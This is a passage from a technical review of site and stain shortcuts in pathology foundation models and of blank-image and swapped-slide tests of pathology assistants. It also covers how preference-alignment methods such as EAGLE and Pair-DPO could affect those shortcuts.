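Here a and b are average distances from a tile to its five nearest tiles of a given kind. For a, those are tiles of another class from the same site, and for b, tiles of the same class from another site. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means that the tile is closer to tiles from its own hospital with a different diagnosis than to tiles from another hospital with the same diagnosis.

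The median margin on the lymph node tiles ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across the 20 encoders and was positive for 13 of them. Virchow2 and CONCH shared the highest median, but the margin was zero or negative for 13% of tiles with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. Encoders with the same median can therefore differ in how many tiles are at risk. With UNI, the margin was zero or negative for 65% of tiles.

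Some encoders may also score well because they were trained on similar slides. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA, ranked seventh on the lymph nodes but first on the TCGA tiles, with a median margin of 0.40 against 0.16 for the runner-up. To check for this effect, Grisi and colleagues compared esophagus tiles from TCGA with those from other sources. Every encoder did better on the TCGA tiles, and Midnight-12k gained the most. It still led on the other tiles, so training on TCGA explains only part of its advantage.

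Encoders for whole slides did not do better. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, classified as benign or cancer, only one of four such encoders, PRISM, had a positive median margin. TITAN's was −0.30. On a larger set of 3,000 biopsies, classified into six grade groups, all four encoders had negative medians. The two sets differ in other ways, so the finer classes may not be the only cause. They are a plausible cause, though, because neighboring grades look more alike than benign tissue and cancer do, while the difference in staining between hospitals stays the same. A site shortcut may therefore be a bigger problem when an assistant grades a tumor than when it detects one.

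The margin and the index both require a site label, so neither can detect an artifact that nobody has recorded.

Scores have risen in 2026. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), further training raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, it brought encoders close to 0.9. Aignostics, a company that helped develop PathoROB, reports in *Atlas 2* (2026) that its own new encoders are the most robust.

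### Training when the hospital predicts cancer

To find out whether a classifier would use the site signal for a diagnosis, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues built training data in which the hospital predicted cancer. They took 14 slides from each of the two CAMELYON16 hospitals, in Nijmegen (Radboud) and Utrecht. Half of the slides from each hospital contained tumor, and each slide supplied 2,500 tiles. From these the team made four training sets. All four had 30,000 tiles, half of them cancer, and differed only in where the cancer came from. The last column shows how often the rule "Radboud means cancer" would be right:

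| Set | Radboud, normal | Radboud, cancer | Utrecht, normal | Utrecht, cancer | Hospital rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, balanced | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 50% |
| Training, mild tie | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 67% |
| Training, strong tie | 2,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 83% |
| Training, complete tie | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Test | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |

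For each encoder and training set, the team trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to tell cancer from normal tissue. The test set reverses the link between hospital and diagnosis, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would get every tile wrong. A classifier that relied only on the tissue would be equally accurate whichever set it had trained on.

After training on the balanced set, the classifiers were right on more than 90% of the test tiles. Accuracy was much lower when hospital and diagnosis were strongly tied in the training set, and it fell below the 50% expected from guessing when they were completely tied. The test tiles and their features were the same each time, so the tissue had not become harder to recognize. The below-chance scores mean that the classifiers were using the hospital to predict the diagnosis, since classifiers that had simply failed to learn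 would have scored about 50%.

With the complete tie, hospital and tissue predict the training labels equally well, so nothing in the data favors the tissue. The result for the strong tie is more worrying, because the classifiers still gave the hospital enough weight to substantially harm their diagnoses, even though it predicts the correct label for only 83% of the training tiles and the tissue is a better predictor. The theory of spurious features predicts this when the tissue features are imperfect.

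The team chose the final version of each classifier using validation tiles with the same mix as the training set. Such tiles would not have exposed the problem, just as they would not have exposed the rule "purple means cancer".

The newer encoders held up slightly better with the mild and strong ties, even though their site signatures were stronger. A linear site probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the signal will do. Recoloring the tiles with stain normalization helped with the stronger ties but left accuracy far below the balanced result.

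The experiment used only 28 slides, four of them for testing, and its five repetitions retrained the classifiers on the same slides. The reported variation therefore doesn't include differences between slides, which could be large.

PathoROB includes a larger version of this experiment, which Grisi and colleagues repeated with their 20 encoders. They gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, then tested on balanced data, where a classifier that relied only on the hospital would do no better than guessing. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three datasets. PathoROB's index predicted the losses almost as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. Both measures are therefore useful warnings despite the index's flaws, because a developer can calculate them before training a classifier.

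They ran the same test on the whole-slide encoders and expressed the loss as a share of the accuracy above guessing. Averaged over all strengths of the tie, the loss was 6.5% for MOOZY (the best encoder), 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. These losses are much smaller than in the 2024 experiment, partly because the test data were balanced instead of reversed and partly because the average includes weak ties.

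Individual errors can be serious. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labeled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose how closely the hospital and the diagnosis were linked. The results show that classifiers will use the site signal when it helps them in training, but not how often the signal helps in the data that developers actually use.

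### Errors without a tie

De Jong and colleagues found that the site influenced classification even where it did not predict the diagnosis. They analyzed ten breast cancer slides and ten colon cancer slides from each of five sites. They classified each tile by its nearest neighbors and, for each mistake, examined the wrong-class neighbors that had caused it. If the site made no difference, one in five of these neighbors would come from the same site as the misclassified tile. The share was higher for every encoder. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbors came from the tile's own site.

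Balanced data protected the linear classifiers in the CAMELYON16 experiment, but not this nearest-neighbors classifier. A linear classifier can learn to give the site little weight, whereas a nearest-neighbors classifier has no weights to adjust, so anything that affects the distances between tiles affects its predictions.

Tools that search for similar images also rely on distances between image features. Dehkharghanian and colleagues searched 40 prostate cancer slides for the five closest matches to each of the ten slides from the University of Pittsburgh. By chance, about 10 of the 50 results would have come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did. A pathologist who used such a tool to find comparable cases would mostly get slides from the same laboratory.

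De Jong and colleagues suspect that the site also affects classifiers with learned weights, even on these data. Logistic regression made more mistakes on the tiles that nearest neighbors often misclassified because of the site. This is weak evidence, since some tiles may be hard for any method.

### What carries over to assistants

None of these experiments involved a pathology assistant, so none compared one before and after preference alignment. They most resemble supervised fine-tuning of an assistant on top of a frozen encoder. But an assistant has far more adjustable layers than a linear classifier, and it answers many kinds of questions. Knowing the hospital an image came from may help with only some of them.

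Subtler diagnostic questions seem more vulnerable to hospital signals. If a site contributed only one type of cancer to TCGA, recognizing the site reveals the cancer type, but this adds little when the organ is easy to recognize. Howard and colleagues found that estrogen receptor status, HER2 levels and mutations in the gene TP53 also varied between sites in breast cancer. The tissue gives less obvious evidence about a mutation than about the organ, so the site adds more information.

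The CAMELYON16 experiment also helps answer whether the later parts of an assistant can ignore a site signal that a frozen encoder passes on. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signal completely from finished features, where site and tissue are probably mixed. Attempts to correct the features give this doubt some support. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that PathoROB's developers combined stain normalization with a correction of the features for site differences, and accuracy still fell.

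But the linear classifiers of Kömen, Dippel and colleagues needed no such removal to classify more than 90% of tiles correctly after balanced training. The features still revealed the hospital almost perfectly, but relying on it would have lowered the classifiers' test accuracy. A single layer on top of a frozen encoder was therefore enough to classify tiles without relying on the hospital, as long as the hospital did not help predict the training labels.

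This is encouraging for preference alignment with the right pairs, at least on a task where the tissue evidence is strong. On harder tasks, such as grading, an assistant that stopped using the site might have too little tissue information to compensate. Its accuracy at familiar hospitals could then fall even though the alignment had worked.

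## Blank-image and swapped-slide tests of pathology assistants

The classifiers in the hospital experiments received only image features, so they had to rely on the tissue, the site signature or both. An assistant also receives a question, and its wording can reveal much of the answer. Some assistants may therefore answer without using the tissue or the stain. Researchers can test for this by removing the slide.

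Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 17 models on 129 slides from CAMELYON16. Each model answered the same question about metastasis with a blank image, with the whole slide, and with only the region annotators had marked as the lesion. A model that reads the tissue should do better with the slide than with the blank, and better still with the lesion. Most of the models gave identical answers in all three conditions. This was true of tile models, whole-slide models, reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and agent systems.

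A metastasis can be tiny, so a model that processes only a sample of a slide's tiles might miss it. Sampling can't explain the results in the lesion condition, because the models were shown the tumor and still answered as they did for a blank image.

If a model gives the same answers when the slide is replaced with a blank image, it cannot be using the stain. Preference alignment therefore has no site shortcut to remove on this task, even if the encoder's features strongly identify the hospital. But the study covered only one diagnostic task, and the model may use the slide on others.

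### The CleanSlide benchmark

To test a wider range of questions, the same team built CleanSlide, a set of 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 TCGA slides from 32 cancer types. Some questions come from older benchmarks, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote most of the new ones from pathology reports. The training and test slides share no patients or sites.

The team also looked for clues to the answer in the wording. One question asked for the grade of a lung tumor "showing moderate differentiation", which is the definition of the correct answer, G2. In others, the correct option was the longest. Qwen3-32B rewrote 12,534 question texts and 25,496 sets of options to remove such clues, but 8.5% of the questions still hint at the answer in their text, and in 25% the correct option is still the longest. Without any slides, Qwen3-32B answers 41% of the questions correctly, compared with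 25% for guessing. It gets 67% on WSI-Bench, an older benchmark of similar size, also without slides.

The test questions form three layers, each a subset of the one before:

- Layer A is the full test set of 28,923 questions.
- Layer B has 13,717 questions. Three general-purpose vision-language models answered every test question without a slide, and the team kept those on which their most common answer was wrong.
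- Layer C has the 2,501 questions that all seven models in a larger group, including SlideChat and Patho-R1, got wrong without a slide.

This selection makes some scores hard to compare. Qwen3-VL-8B was one of the three models used to screen Layer B, so the layer consists largely of its own mistakes, and its blind score there is only 3.06%. With the slide, it scores 22.06%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The score would also have risen if the image had only made the model change its answers at random. SlideChat's 8.76% on Layer C has the same problem, because its own blind errors helped define the layer.

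The answer key is imperfect too. Pathologists reviewed a sample of the questions taken from older benchmarks and estimated that 82% required the slide and 86% had a medically correct answer, so even an excellent reader of slides would fall well short of 100%.

### Evidence-weighted accuracy

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues summarize image use on Layer B with a measure they call evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA):

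EWA = accuracy with slide × max(0, (accuracy with slide − blind score) / (1 − blind score))

The fraction measures how much of the possible improvement over the blind score the model achieves when given the slide. Multiplying by accuracy keeps a model from scoring well if it uses the image but is usually wrong. The team reports the result multiplied by 100.

Patho-R1 answers 41.67% of Layer B questions correctly with the slide and 39.75% with a blank image. Its EWA is 0.4167 × (0.0192 / 0.6025) = 0.0133, or 1.33%. PairSlide, the team's own model, scores 67.35% with the slide and 57.76% with a blank image, so its EWA is 0.6735 × (0.0959 / 0.4224) = 0.1529, or 15.29%.

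The paper's abstract describes the second result as a 15.29% gain from image evidence, which is easy to misread as percentage points, but the slide raises PairSlide's accuracy by 9.59 points. PairSlide also has the highest blind score of all the models in the CleanSlide comparison, so a model can get better at guessing from the question and at using the slide at the same time.

EWA counts a negative gain as zero, so it doesn't show when the image lowers a model's score. SmartPath-R1, another reasoning model, scored 51.21% on questions about BCNB slides with a blank image and 48.16% with the real one. Its EWA is 0.00, the same as for a model that doesn't use the slide.

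### Pairs of slides with opposite findings

A blank image is unlike anything an assistant normally receives, but swapping one real slide for another avoids this problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues paired slides from different patients with the same cancer type and the same site, where one patient's report records a finding such as necrosis as present and the other's as absent. The model answers the same question about both slides.

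Sensitivity measures how much the answer probabilities change between the two slides. It is the sum of the absolute differences over the answer options, averaged over all pairs. If a model gives "present" a probability of 0.6 on one slide and 0.5 on the other, and "absent" 0.4 and 0.5, the sensitivity for that pair is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The maximum is 2. The team points out that a model can have a high sensitivity because it reacts to staining or noise.

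Directional accuracy measures whether the model's answer changes correctly when the slide is swapped. It uses only pairs of slides for which the model gives two different answers, one of which is correct for the first slide. The score is the share of these pairs in which the model gives that answer for the first slide rather than the second. If it does so in 26 of 40 such pairs, its directional accuracy is 65%. Changes unrelated to the finding would give 50%.

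After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, PairSlide had a sensitivity of 0.072 and a directional accuracy of 59.1% (95% confidence interval 51.9% to 66.1%). Its answers barely changed, but when they did, the change matched the finding somewhat more often than chance. Some stability is legitimate, because a report covers the whole specimen and the finding may be missing from a given slide. The only pathology assistants for which the team reports these two measures are versions of its own model.

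Both slides in a pair come from the same site, so a model cannot tell them apart by a signature common to all of that site's slides. Directional accuracy is therefore better evidence of tissue reading than EWA, but the test cannot detect a site shortcut. A model could rely heavily on the site signature for its diagnoses and still shift its answer in the right direction when only the tissue changes.

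*PathoJev* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a model that outputs answer probabilities instead of writing text. The test paired slides from the same TCGA cancer project, using statements that were true of one slide and false of the other. The model ranked the slide that matched the statement higher 73% of the time, compared with 51% for a version that received only text. Slides in a pair could come from different hospitals, so stain differences may have contributed, although none of the training slides for these statements came from the test hospitals.

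Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a more complete version of the swap on chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They took the yes-or-no questions that each of eight systems had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding, and in the other it had the same label. A system that reads the image well would change its answer only when the label changed.

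LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it did not, so it was reacting to something in the images other than the finding. Three other vision-language models changed about half of their correct answers when the label changed, but also 22% to 26% when it stayed the same. A simple classifier on frozen image features followed the label more closely than any of them. An encoder can therefore provide usable evidence that an assistant does not use, although the classifier had a different encoder from these assistants.

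The pathology tests lack a same-label swap, in which a slide is replaced by one with the same finding from a different hospital. A change in the answer would suggest that the model was responding to the site signature or to other differences between the patients. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues held the site fixed, which was sensible for measuring tissue reading but leaves the influence of the site unmeasured.

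### Scores by type of post-training

The table compares ten assistants by their last stage of training. The first three columns of numbers are for Layer B of CleanSlide, and the last two come from 7,274 questions on BCNB and 240 on CPTAC.

| Model | Last training stage | With slide | Blind | EWA, CleanSlide | EWA, BCNB | EWA, CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Supervised | 32.92% | 32.90% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
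| Quilt-LLaVA | Supervised | 31.93% | 31.54% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 2.89 |
| PathGen-LLaVA | Supervised | 39.53% | 36.83% | 1.69 | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| WSI-LLaVA | Supervised | 46.62% | 43.44% | 2.62 | 1.41 | 5.40 |
| SlideChat | Supervised | 44.72% | 41.01% | 2.81 | 5.67 | 3.66 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Reward for correct answers | 27.39% | 27.94% | 0.00 | 2.17 | 0.00 |
| ScaleReasoner-R1 | Reward for correct answers | 21.80% | 21.70% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 4.66 |
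| Patho-R1 | Reward for correct answers | 41.67% | 39.75% | 1.33 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| EAGLE | Preference pairs | – | – | – | 12.48 | 14.28 |
| PairSlide | Preference pairs | 67.35% | 57.76% | 15.29 | 11.16 | 15.28 |

The three models trained with a reward for correct answers score between 0.00 and 1.33 on CleanSlide. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not by itself make a model use the image. This is a fair conclusion, but the table gives little reason to think that the reward made things worse, since the three supervised models that also work from tiles score about the same, between 0.01 and 1.69. WSI-LLaVA and SlideChat do better, but they take in the whole slide, whereas the reward-trained models answer from 30 tiles and a majority vote. The test also takes each model's most probable answer letter directly, which may disadvantage models that normally write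 out their reasoning first.

Much of PairSlide's lead on CleanSlide comes from its training data. It is one of only two models in the team's comparison trained on CleanSlide questions. The other, a version of SlideChat with no preference stage, has an EWA of 9.40. Some of the published models were trained on the older benchmarks that supplied part of CleanSlide, so the team treats those models' accuracies and blind scores as upper bounds.

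EAGLE is the most interesting row because it is a published model that another group tested on outside data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues list it in their results without a citation, but their references include only one EAGLE, so it is almost certainly the model that Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained with DPO in *EAGLE* (2025).

Quilt-LLaVA offers a rough idea of what EAGLE might have scored before alignment. Ding and colleagues started from the instruction data that the developers of Quilt-LLaVA had made, and their model before DPO had an average recall of 42.9% on four sets of pathology questions, close to Quilt-LLaVA's 44.1%. The two compare as follows:

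| Model | BCNB, with slide | BCNB, blind | CPTAC, with slide | CPTAC, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt-LLaVA | 42.52% | 43.73% | 47.92% | 44.58% |
| EAGLE | 55.64% | 42.81% | 44.17% | 17.50% |

On BCNB, EAGLE and Quilt-LLaVA have nearly equal blind scores, but EAGLE scores 13 points higher with the slide, as one would expect if alignment had taught it to use the image. On CPTAC, EAGLE is no better with the slide than Quilt-LLaVA. Its high EWA there comes entirely from a very low blind score, which may only mean that its default answers to a blank image happen to be wrong. The BCNB result is therefore the stronger evidence, but it still compares two separately trained models. Ding and colleagues did not run a blank-image test before and after DPO.

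*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine forms of DPO on two medical models. Every form raised accuracy on medical image questions, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while supervised fine-tuning alone raised it by 2.3 and 2.8 points on the two models. The study reports no blind scores, so we can't tell how much of either gain came from the images.

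### Reward training before and after

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is a study of reward training, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026). It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other developers had trained with a reward for correct answers, one on medical questions without images and one on questions with images. The test had 400 questions, a quarter of them from the pathology set PathVQA. The test conditions included a blank gray image, no image, and an image cut into small squares and rearranged.

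| Model | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Reward, questions without images | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Reward, questions with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |

Training with images raised accuracy by 20 points when the model was tested without an image, but by only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error, when it was tested with the real image. Zafar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on the text. The accuracy gap between the real image and a blank one changed much less, from 13.0 points before training to 12.5 after. EWA calculated from these averages would fall from 19.0 to 5.2 with no image as the baseline, but rise slightly, from 13.0 to 13.7, with a blank image as the baseline.

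A likely explanation is that the starting model performed poorly when the image was missing, and reward training fixed this. The version trained without images improved by 12.5 points on the same test, although its training could hardly have taught it to ignore images. The blank-image comparison therefore seems more reliable, and it suggests that reward training left the model's use of images roughly unchanged.

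The prompt can change a model's score when there is no image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without saying so. Tests before and after alignment therefore have to use the same blank input and the same prompt.

Other studies disagree about what reward training does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested medical models with blank and shuffled images, reports that reward training made them more accurate but less dependent on the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports the reverse for general images. In its tests, reward training made a small model with a frozen vision encoder more accurate on questions that models could seldom answer without the picture, and the improvement carried over to other datasets.

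The difference between the training questions could explain both results. When the questions require the image, guessing from the text brings little reward, so the model has to learn to use the image.

### Reliance on the wording

Many medical assistants seem to rely more on the question than on the image. In *PathoJev*, removing the slide left the smaller of two models with 84% to 90% of its accuracy on three whole-slide benchmarks. On WSI-Bench, that model scored 80.3% without an image, almost as much as SlideChat's 81.8% with the slide. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) reports average scores of 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 53.5% for Gemini-3-Pro on pathology questions without images. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), replacing the image lowered the accuracy of the medical model MedGemma only from 76% to 72%, while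 misleading text pushed every model tested below chance.

The questions themselves partly explain why models can score well without the image. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) gave GPT-5 a way to move around a slide and compared it with GPT-5 working from text alone. Access to the slide raised accuracy only from 54.0% to 58.0% on SlideBench questions, but from 2.3% to 32.3% on naming the cancer type in TCGA slides. The same model thus used the image heavily when the wording gave few clues to the answer.

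Relying on wording is a different shortcut from relying on stain or scanner, and fixing one can introduce the other. Suppose alignment teaches a model to use slides it previously ignored. If diagnosis correlates with hospital in the training slides, the model may learn the hospital's stain along with the tissue. Its EWA would rise, but it would also have a new site shortcut.

### Gains that come from stain

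EWA gives full credit for a correct answer based on the stain. In the earlier example of 200 slides, half of them cancerous, a model that ignores the cells and follows the rule "purple means cancer" scores 90% with the slides and 50% with blank images. Its EWA is 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.5) = 0.72, or 72, which is more than four times PairSlide's score.

CleanSlide makes such an extreme result unlikely, because its test slides come from sites outside its training data. A link between one hospital's stain and one diagnosis should not help at those sites unless one of them has a similar stain and similar patients. The BCNB and CPTAC slides also come from outside the TCGA sites, so EAGLE's and PairSlide's gains on these slides probably come largely from tissue. But a shortcut that stops helping at a new hospital can still cause errors there, and an average gain from the image can hide them.

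Shuffling an image keeps its colors and destroys its layout, but this doesn't reliably show whether a model relies on color. In the experiment by Zafar and colleagues, the starting model did no better with shuffled images than with blank ones, and the version trained on images did 2.5 points better. With 400 questions, most of them not about pathology, that difference could easily be chance. The method suits pathology less well than radiology because small squares of tissue still contain nuclei, so a model that diagnosed cancer from their shape would appear to be using color.

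## Training experiments with different preference pairs

In theory, the choice of pairs determines how preference alignment affects a site shortcut. Developers of medical assistants build their pairs in very different ways, though most want a model that invents fewer findings or makes more use of the image. The two main examples in pathology are EAGLE, which compares two answers about one image, and Pair-DPO, which compares two slides. Neither team measured its model's reliance on site before and after training, so the best evidence comes from working out how the pairs and losses could affect a shortcut.

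### EAGLE's pairs

After supervised fine-tuning, Ding and colleagues saw the model describe things that were not in the image and default to common diagnoses. They built EAGLE to correct both faults. They created more than 150,000 preference pairs without asking pathologists to judge any answers. The fine-tuned model wrote both answers in each pair.

To generate each preferred answer, the team told the model in a prompt that it specialized in pathological diagnosis and asked it for a high-quality answer. The team calls this step "expert-verified", but the expert is a role in the prompt, and nobody checked the answer against the image. Reference answers were available, but the team used the model's own, partly because they often contained more detail.

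The method for the rejected answer depended on whether the image showed a tumor. Four pathology networks, including UNI, voted on each patch of the image:

- If they found a tumor, the software used the tumor patches to mask the image. The model then answered from the masked image, with a prompt that asked for a low-quality answer that was relevant but different in meaning.
- If they found no tumor, the software looked for medical terms that the preferred answer shared with the reference answer. It replaced them with terms that appeared only in the reference answer, and the model smoothed the wording.

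The second method can have the side effect of discouraging correct findings that the preferred answer missed. If the reference answer mentions distorted glands and inflammation, but the preferred answer mentions only distorted glands, the rejected answer will mention inflammation instead. Training on this pair then discourages the model from mentioning inflammation, even though it is a correct finding.

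DPO updated the projector and the language model, while the image encoder stayed frozen. The improved model then generated new preference pairs for another round of training. The table shows recall on four sets of questions. The third and fourth sets contain the same questions, but only the third marks the relevant part of each image with red ellipses.

| Rounds of DPO | PathVQA | Quilt-VQA | With ellipses | Without ellipses | Average |
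|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 55.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 42.9% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 64.1% | 63.4% | 62.1% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 66.4% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 66.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 65.2% | 62.9% | 62.6% | 51.0% |

A ten-point gain in recall over two rounds is large. But recall in such tests is usually the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, so a longer answer can score higher without being more accurate.

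Another of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of where the gain came from. One round of DPO with simpler versions of both answers gave an average of 46.1%. Using the expert prompt for the preferred answers raised this to 49.9%. Then using the tumor and term methods for the rejected answers, instead of adding random noise, raised it only to 50.9%. The expert prompt, which asks for a better answer, therefore contributed almost four times as much as the tumor and term methods. This looks more like a change in how the model answers than in how it reads tissue, although EAGLE's results with real and blank BCNB images suggest that it does use the image.

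The pairs don't vary site or stain, because both answers are about the same image and the software never changes the image's color, scanner or source. The training images come from histopathology videos rather than a collection with site codes, such as TCGA, so the team had no easy way to balance the diagnoses within each hospital.

Pairs of this kind, in which the fine-tuned model writes the preferred answer and nobody corrects it, could even strengthen a site shortcut. If the model calls every purple slide cancer, its preferred answer for a benign purple slide will be "cancer". If the rejected answer gives another diagnosis, the pair rewards the shortcut. The same problem affects a model that defaults to common diagnoses, since it will tend to write the common diagnosis as its preferred answer.

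Ding and colleagues argue that wrong pairs do little harm because correct pairs outnumber them. This is reasonable for random errors, which largely cancel out, but errors from a site shortcut don't cancel out because they all point in the same direction.

### How Pair-DPO works

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed Pair-DPO to make the model's preferred answer depend on the slide rather than the wording. They built the training pairs the same way as the pairs in their swapped-slide test. The two patients in each pair share a cancer type and a site, and a finding such as necrosis is present in the report for slide A and absent in the report for slide B. The model gets the same question about both slides. Relative to the reference model, training makes "present" more probable on A than on B, and "absent" more probable on B than on A.

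The reward for an answer y on a slide x is the change in its log-probability since the reference model:

r(y|x) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The loss for a pair is

loss = −½ · log σ(β · [r(present|A) − r(present|B)]) − ½ · log σ(β · [r(absent|B) − r(absent|A)])

Each square bracket contains one answer and two slides. In ordinary DPO, the corresponding bracket contains two answers and one slide.

The team justifies this loss by arguing that signals shared by both slides cancel. They split the reward into a part that depends only on what the slides have in common, such as the question, the cancer type and the site's staining style, and a part that depends on everything else. If training raises the reward for "present" by 0.5 on both slides because of their common stain, the difference in the first bracket stays the same. In ordinary DPO, a general preference for "present" over "absent" does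 not cancel, so the model can lower the loss by learning which answer is more common.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took both slides from one site to keep the model from telling them apart by the site's stain.

### The step-matched comparison

After caption training and supervised fine-tuning on CleanSlide questions, PairSlide was trained for 2,000 more steps. About 26% of these steps used a slide pair, and the rest used two ordinary questions. Every step included the supervised loss, which raises the probability of the correct answer, and the pair steps added the Pair-DPO loss with a weight of 5. The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

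To separate the effect of the pairs from that of extra training, the team trained other versions from the same starting model for the same number of steps. One used only the supervised loss. Another used mDPO, an earlier method that compares the model's confidence in the correct answer on an original image and on a damaged copy. Two more used only the pair losses. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

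| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Sensitivity | Directional accuracy | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 (0.067–0.080) | 59.1% (51.9–66.1) | 12.70 (9.91–15.49) |
| Supervised only | 0.084 (0.080–0.088) | 60.5% (55.4–66.4) | 12.55 (9.70–14.80) |
| Supervised and mDPO | 0.090 (0.085–0.096) | 60.7% (54.5–67.0) | 13.94 (10.98–16.91) |
| Supervised and Pair-DPO | 0.108 (0.102–0.114) | 65.5% (60.8–70.2) | 15.29 (12.38–18.21) |
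| mDPO only | 0.067 (0.062–0.073) | 57.7% (50.0–65.1) | 13.88 (11.13–16.63) |
| Pair-DPO only | 0.190 (0.180–0.202) | 64.8% (61.2–68.4) | 16.69 (13.96–19.43) |

Pair-DPO led on all three measures, but only its gain in sensitivity clearly exceeds the uncertainty. The intervals for evidence-weighted accuracy (EWA) and directional accuracy overlap widely. Every version answered the same test questions, so analyzing the differences directly might be more conclusive, but the team does not report doing so.

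The starting model already had an EWA of 12.70, so Pair-DPO and the accompanying supervised steps account for only about 2.6 points of PairSlide's 15.29.

Pair-DPO alone raised sensitivity much further, to 0.190, while directional accuracy stayed at about 65%. The model's answers depended more on which slide it received, but when an answer changed, the change was no more likely to be correct. Sensitivity also grew with the number of preference pairs. A tenth of them was enough to beat supervised training, and the gains had not leveled off when the team used them all.

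The comparison does not include ordinary DPO, which trains the model on pairs of answers about the same slide. It therefore does not show whether the kind of alignment EAGLE received would have increased or reduced PairSlide's use of the tissue.

### Artifacts from edited slides

The original mDPO damages an image by cropping it. For slides, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead removed the tiles relevant to the pathology. The model was supposed to become less confident in the correct answer because the evidence was missing.

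Removing tiles also leaves other traces, since the damaged slide has fewer tiles and has gaps where the tumor or necrosis used to be. A model can reduce the loss by learning to lower its confidence whenever it detects such a gap, but this new shortcut feature is useless on real slides, which have had no tiles removed.

The team suspects this happened, because sensitivity to real slide pairs was lower with mDPO alone (0.067) than with mDPO and supervised training together (0.090). The evidence is indirect. The lower figure is close to the starting model's 0.072, so training on edited slides may have taught the model little about real ones. A more direct test would remove the same number of irrelevant tiles. If the model's confidence fell just as much, it would be reacting to the edit.

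### What Pair-DPO does to an existing shortcut

The cancellation argument concerns what a model can learn from the pairs, and does not settle what happens to a site shortcut the model already has. A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate this.

Suppose "present" and "absent" are the only answers, and the model's log-odds for "present" are calculated from a tissue score t and a site score s. The tissue score is added on slide A and subtracted on slide B. The site score is added on both, because both slides come from a hospital where the finding is common. The reference model does not use the tissue (t = 0) and has a site score of 2, so it gives "present" a probability of 88% on either slide. β is 1.

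| Tissue score | Site score | Pair-DPO loss | Supervised loss on the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

As long as the model ignores the tissue, changing its site score does not change the Pair-DPO loss. This confirms the team's claim that a shared signal alone cannot lower the loss. It also means the loss does not penalize the model for keeping its shortcut.

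The cancellation is no longer exact once the model starts to use the tissue. At a tissue score of 1, the loss is slightly lower without the site score because a probability cannot exceed 1. When the site has already raised "present" to 88%, evidence of necrosis can raise it only a little more, so the model has difficulty separating the two slides on that answer. Pair-DPO therefore indirectly discourages the shortcut to some extent, but it may not remove it. If the reference model had started with a tissue score of 1 and training raised that to 2, the loss would be lowest at a site score of 1, not 0.

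PairSlide's training also applied a supervised loss to each pair, which discourages use of the site score more strongly than the preference loss does. A site score that lowers the supervised loss on slide A raises it by more on slide B, and this loss does not measure change from a reference model. In the example, dropping the site score cuts the supervised loss from 0.68 to 0.31. The supervised-only version used the same slides and supervised loss, so it would have shared this benefit. The ordinary questions in the other 74% of steps could push the site score back up if their answers correlate with site.

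PairSlide's training could thus weaken a site shortcut, but only where suitable pairs exist. A hospital whose reports all record necrosis provides no pairs for that finding. The training cannot weaken shortcuts for cancer type, because both slides in a pair always show the same type.

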